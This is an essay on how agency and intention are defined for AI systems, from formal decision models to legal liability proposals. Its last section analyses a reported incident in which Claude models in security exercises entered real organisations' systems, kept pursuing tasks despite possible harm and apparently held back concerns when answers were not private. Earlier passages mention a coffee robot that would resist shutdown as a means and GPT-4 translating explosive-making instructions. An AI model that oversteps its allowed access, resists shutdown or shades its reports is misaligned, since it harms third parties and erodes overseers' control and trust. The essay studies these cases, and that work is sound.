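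Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

- going right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70
- going left: (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30

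Suppose experimenters now put the cheese on the right with probability 0.1 and give the mouse time to learn this. The two figures swap, so a mouse that adapts will go left, and one that still turns right fails the test.

Experimenters can also find out what the mouse values for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice was, so its position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

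The test gives a plausible answer about the climber whose nerves made him loosen his grip. Suppose the other man would have fallen if the climber had tightened his grip instead. The thought of being rid of him might have unnerved the climber just as much, and his grip might still have loosened. His movement did not depend on its effects in the way the mouse's does.

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. An existing thermostat would not adapt if an engineer rewired its heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same about many trained programs, whose policies no longer change once training is over.

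### Intention as commitment

In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention as "choice with commitment". Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes this as a sharper formal version of an idea that artificial intelligence researchers had taken from Bratman. Cohen and Levesque begin with a *persistent goal*. Someone has a persistent goal that something be true if:

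1. she believes that it is not true now;
2. she has the goal that it be true later;
3. she will not give up this goal until she believes either that it has come true or that it never will.

In Cohen and Levesque's model, an agent intends to do something if she has the persistent goal of having done it and of having believed just beforehand that she was about to do it. The belief requirement rules out doing it by accident. If she intends to build a squirrel house, she keeps that goal until she has built one or thinks she never can. Most people also drop a plan when the reason for it disappears, so Cohen and Levesque gave a second, less strict definition that allows for this.

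Both versions define an intention as belonging to someone who can act, so they presuppose an agent. They also separate agency from intention, since a mouse that might lose interest in the cheese at any moment has no persistent goal but can still pass Kenton's test for agency.

### Intention as the reason for a choice

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention *with which* an agent acts, and their definition does not require commitment. Their basic idea is that someone who acts to bring about an outcome would not need to act if the outcome were going to happen anyway. More exactly, an agent who does *a* intends to cause an outcome if some alternative action would be at least as good for her, provided that it was certain to have the same outcome.

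Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Ward and colleagues use this example without numbers, but adding them makes the test for intention easier to follow. Suppose Bob values the insurance payment at 10, the loss of his garage at −4 and the loss of Alice's car at −1, since he would rather not harm her. Lighting the fire is then worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. We test what he intends by asking how much doing nothing would be worth to him if it led to one of the fire's outcomes.

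| What would happen even if Bob did nothing | Value of doing nothing | Value of lighting the fire | Does Bob intend this outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer would pay him | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Alice's car would be destroyed | −1 | 5 | No |

Bob also intends the garage to burn, as a means to his end, although he dislikes losing it. If lightning were about to burn down the garage and the car with it, and the insurer would pay, then doing nothing would be worth 5, the same as lighting the fire. In the same way, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and work the machine, and to resist being switched off if it has to.

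People often have several reasons for one choice. Alice might give to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and reduces her tax, and keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes, Y, for which

U(*a*) ≤ U(*a*′, given Y)

where *a* is the action, *a*′ is an alternative, and U is the utility the agent expects. The right-hand side is how good the alternative would be if the outcomes in Y came about just as they would have after *a*. The set must contain nothing superfluous, meaning that the inequality would fail without any one of its members. The agent intends every outcome in such a set. The newsletter that Alice receives as a donor is not in it, so she does not intend to get the newsletter. A similar condition excludes outcomes that would have occurred by chance whatever the agent did.

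Because U depends on what the agent believes, this definition is hard to apply to a machine. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once the outcome is certain. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always maximises its expected utility and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

One program had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program kept going right, so it had not been going right to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places changed course in the same test, so getting the coin was one of its intentions.

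The behavioural version gave a strange result with the language model GPT-4, which translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would learn to make the explosive. A much more likely explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. To test for an intention, researchers need to make the outcome certain without changing anything else that affects the system's behaviour, which is difficult with a prompt.

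### What the order of definition proves

Recent work mostly treats agency and intention as separate. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) returns to a distinction that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings drew in 1995. Their weak notion of agency requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment and initiative. Only their stronger notion adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes two numerical measures for judging accidents after they happen. Roughly, *agency* measures how much the system could have affected the chance of the accident, and the *intention quotient* measures how close it came to making the accident as likely as possible. A car could therefore score high on agency and low on intention.

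Dias Ferreira reverses the usual order, holding that nothing is an agent unless it has at least some degree of perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters, constraints and feedback. By intent he means whatever the system is committed to. He is writing about personal assistants that stay with their users all day and have to decide when to interrupt them, so it makes sense to start with standing commitments. Orseau and colleagues wanted to classify a system from its movements alone, and requiring commitment would have made that harder.

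Researchers can thus define the terms in either order to suit their purposes, and their choice does not show which concept people need in order to understand the other. But the definitions are some evidence about whether agency can be defined without intention. Davidson looked for an account of agency that did not use the concept of intention and found none. Kenton's definition is a candidate, and it does not assume which events are somebody's decisions. However, few people would call a thermostat and its designers a single agent, so the definition may not capture the ordinary concept.

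These models also do not contain an agent that intends nothing in Ward's sense. If an agent does better by her choice than she would by some alternative, she must intend some outcome, because the alternative would be just as good if everything she values were going to happen anyway. The mouse, for example, intends to get the cheese. The models separate agency from commitment to a plan, but not from acting for the sake of an outcome.

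### Ayres and Balkin's agents without intentions

Lawyers use "agent" in another sense. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the American legal definition of an agent as someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. Software does not agree to anything, so a program could pass every test described so far and still not be an agent in this sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also notes that computer scientists define agency differently from lawyers and economists.

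Intention raises the more serious legal problem. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a senator, perhaps nobody had that state of mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that such rules could protect people who use AI from liability.

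They propose that the law treat AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions, and hold the people behind the programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care. In the defamation case, a court would ask whether the designers had been negligent, as it would with a defective product, rather than what the model knew. A company also could not lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with a program.

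Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's actual states of mind mainly to protect their freedom. Someone who could lose a lawsuit over an honest mistake might decide not to speak at all, whereas a program has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. The argument is a good one for the program itself, but fear of lawsuits might lead its developers to block true statements about public figures as well as false ones.

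Despite their title, Ayres and Balkin keep a role for intention. Where a law requires one, they would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Courts already do something similar with people. If someone acts knowing that a result is certain or almost certain, American tort law treats her as if she had wanted it. In law, then, Bob intended to destroy Alice's car, although on Ward's definition he did not.

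### Gervais and Nay's legal intention

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), think it does not matter for the law whether AI systems really have intentions. Courts use the idea of intent to decide which agreements are binding, whom to blame and who should bear a risk, often without finding out what anyone was thinking. In a 1954 case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court looked at what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds.

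Gervais and Nay therefore suggest that courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes. The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. They list five factors that favour this: the system acts on its own initiative, it persists towards a goal, its design leads people to rely on it, nobody can explain its behaviour, and it operates in a high-risk setting such as healthcare.

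Only the first two factors are much evidence of intention in the ordinary sense. Obscure workings or ill users do not make a system more purposeful. The other factors are reasons for holding somebody liable when things go wrong, which fits Gervais and Nay's view that the law uses intent as a tool rather than to describe a mind.

They tested persistence by asking an AI agent to build a working server while they introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. When it gave up, it reported that the obstacles made the task impossible. This is close to what Cohen and Levesque's definition requires, which is that an agent gives up a goal only when she has achieved it or believes she never will. However, the agent had only one task and no competing goal.

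Both proposals make people and companies liable instead of machines, so they are closer than their titles suggest. They seem to differ most when a program does something its owner could not have foreseen. Suppose a company tells a program to negotiate good prices, and the program invents a new way of deceiving suppliers. Ayres and Balkin would presume only that it intended the foreseeable results. Gervais and Nay would count the gap between what the company asked for and what the program did as itself a reason to treat the deception as intentional, and would hold the company responsible.

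Both proposals need a person or company to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who warns that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human to hold responsible. Dias Ferreira would prevent this by requiring every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction based on agency instead of intention to help courts trace who is to blame for what an AI system does.

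### Claude in real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic called their conduct reckless, meaning that they tended to keep trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm. It also found that they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It found no attempt to conceal their actions and no goals beyond their assigned tasks.

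These descriptions require different things of the models:

| Description | What has to be true of the model |
|---|---|
| It entered real systems | At most, that it is an agent |
| It was pursuing its task | It acts for the sake of an outcome |
| It was reckless, in Anthropic's sense | It keeps pursuing a goal when this could cause harm |
| It was reckless, in the criminal law's sense | It is aware of a serious risk and disregards it |
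| It tried to conceal what it had done | It intends that others not find out |

Anthropic ran experiments that help to show what the model Claude Mythos 5 was aiming at. Researchers restarted it from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, and changed the evidence about whether its surroundings were real. When the signs suggested they were real, the model said that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs whether the signs pointed to a real system or a fake one. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real reliably stopped it from carrying out the original plan.

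If the model had been trying to harm real companies, signs that its targets were fake should have deterred it. The harm therefore looks more like the loss of Alice's car than like the insurance payment. Getting into the systems was a means to completing the task, so the model intended to do that in Ward's sense. Davidson might have said that its action was intentional under the description "getting into this system" but not under "harming a real company".

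It is harder to say whether the model was reckless in the legal sense, because that depends on what it was aware of. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but this does not prove that it knew at the time that the systems were real. Anthropic also found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

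The finding about concealment is reassuring only if the models were capable of trying to conceal something. A thermostat conceals nothing either, because it cannot try. Mythos 5 showed some sign of adjusting what it disclosed. It admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when researchers described the question as private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people, although the effect was not large. Holding back a doubt when questioned is different from hiding evidence of an intrusion, but doing either on purpose would require an intention.

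A court that followed Ayres and Balkin could leave these questions open and ask whether Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises had taken reasonable care to isolate the exercises from the internet. In a claim for damages, Gervais and Nay would also count the models' persistence as a reason to treat the intrusions as intentional. In a criminal case, they would apply the recklessness test to people and ask whether anyone had knowingly ignored a serious risk. Anthropic's description of its models as reckless does not establish whether any person did so. But a developer that now ran similar tests without checking the internet connection would find it harder to say it had been unaware of the danger.
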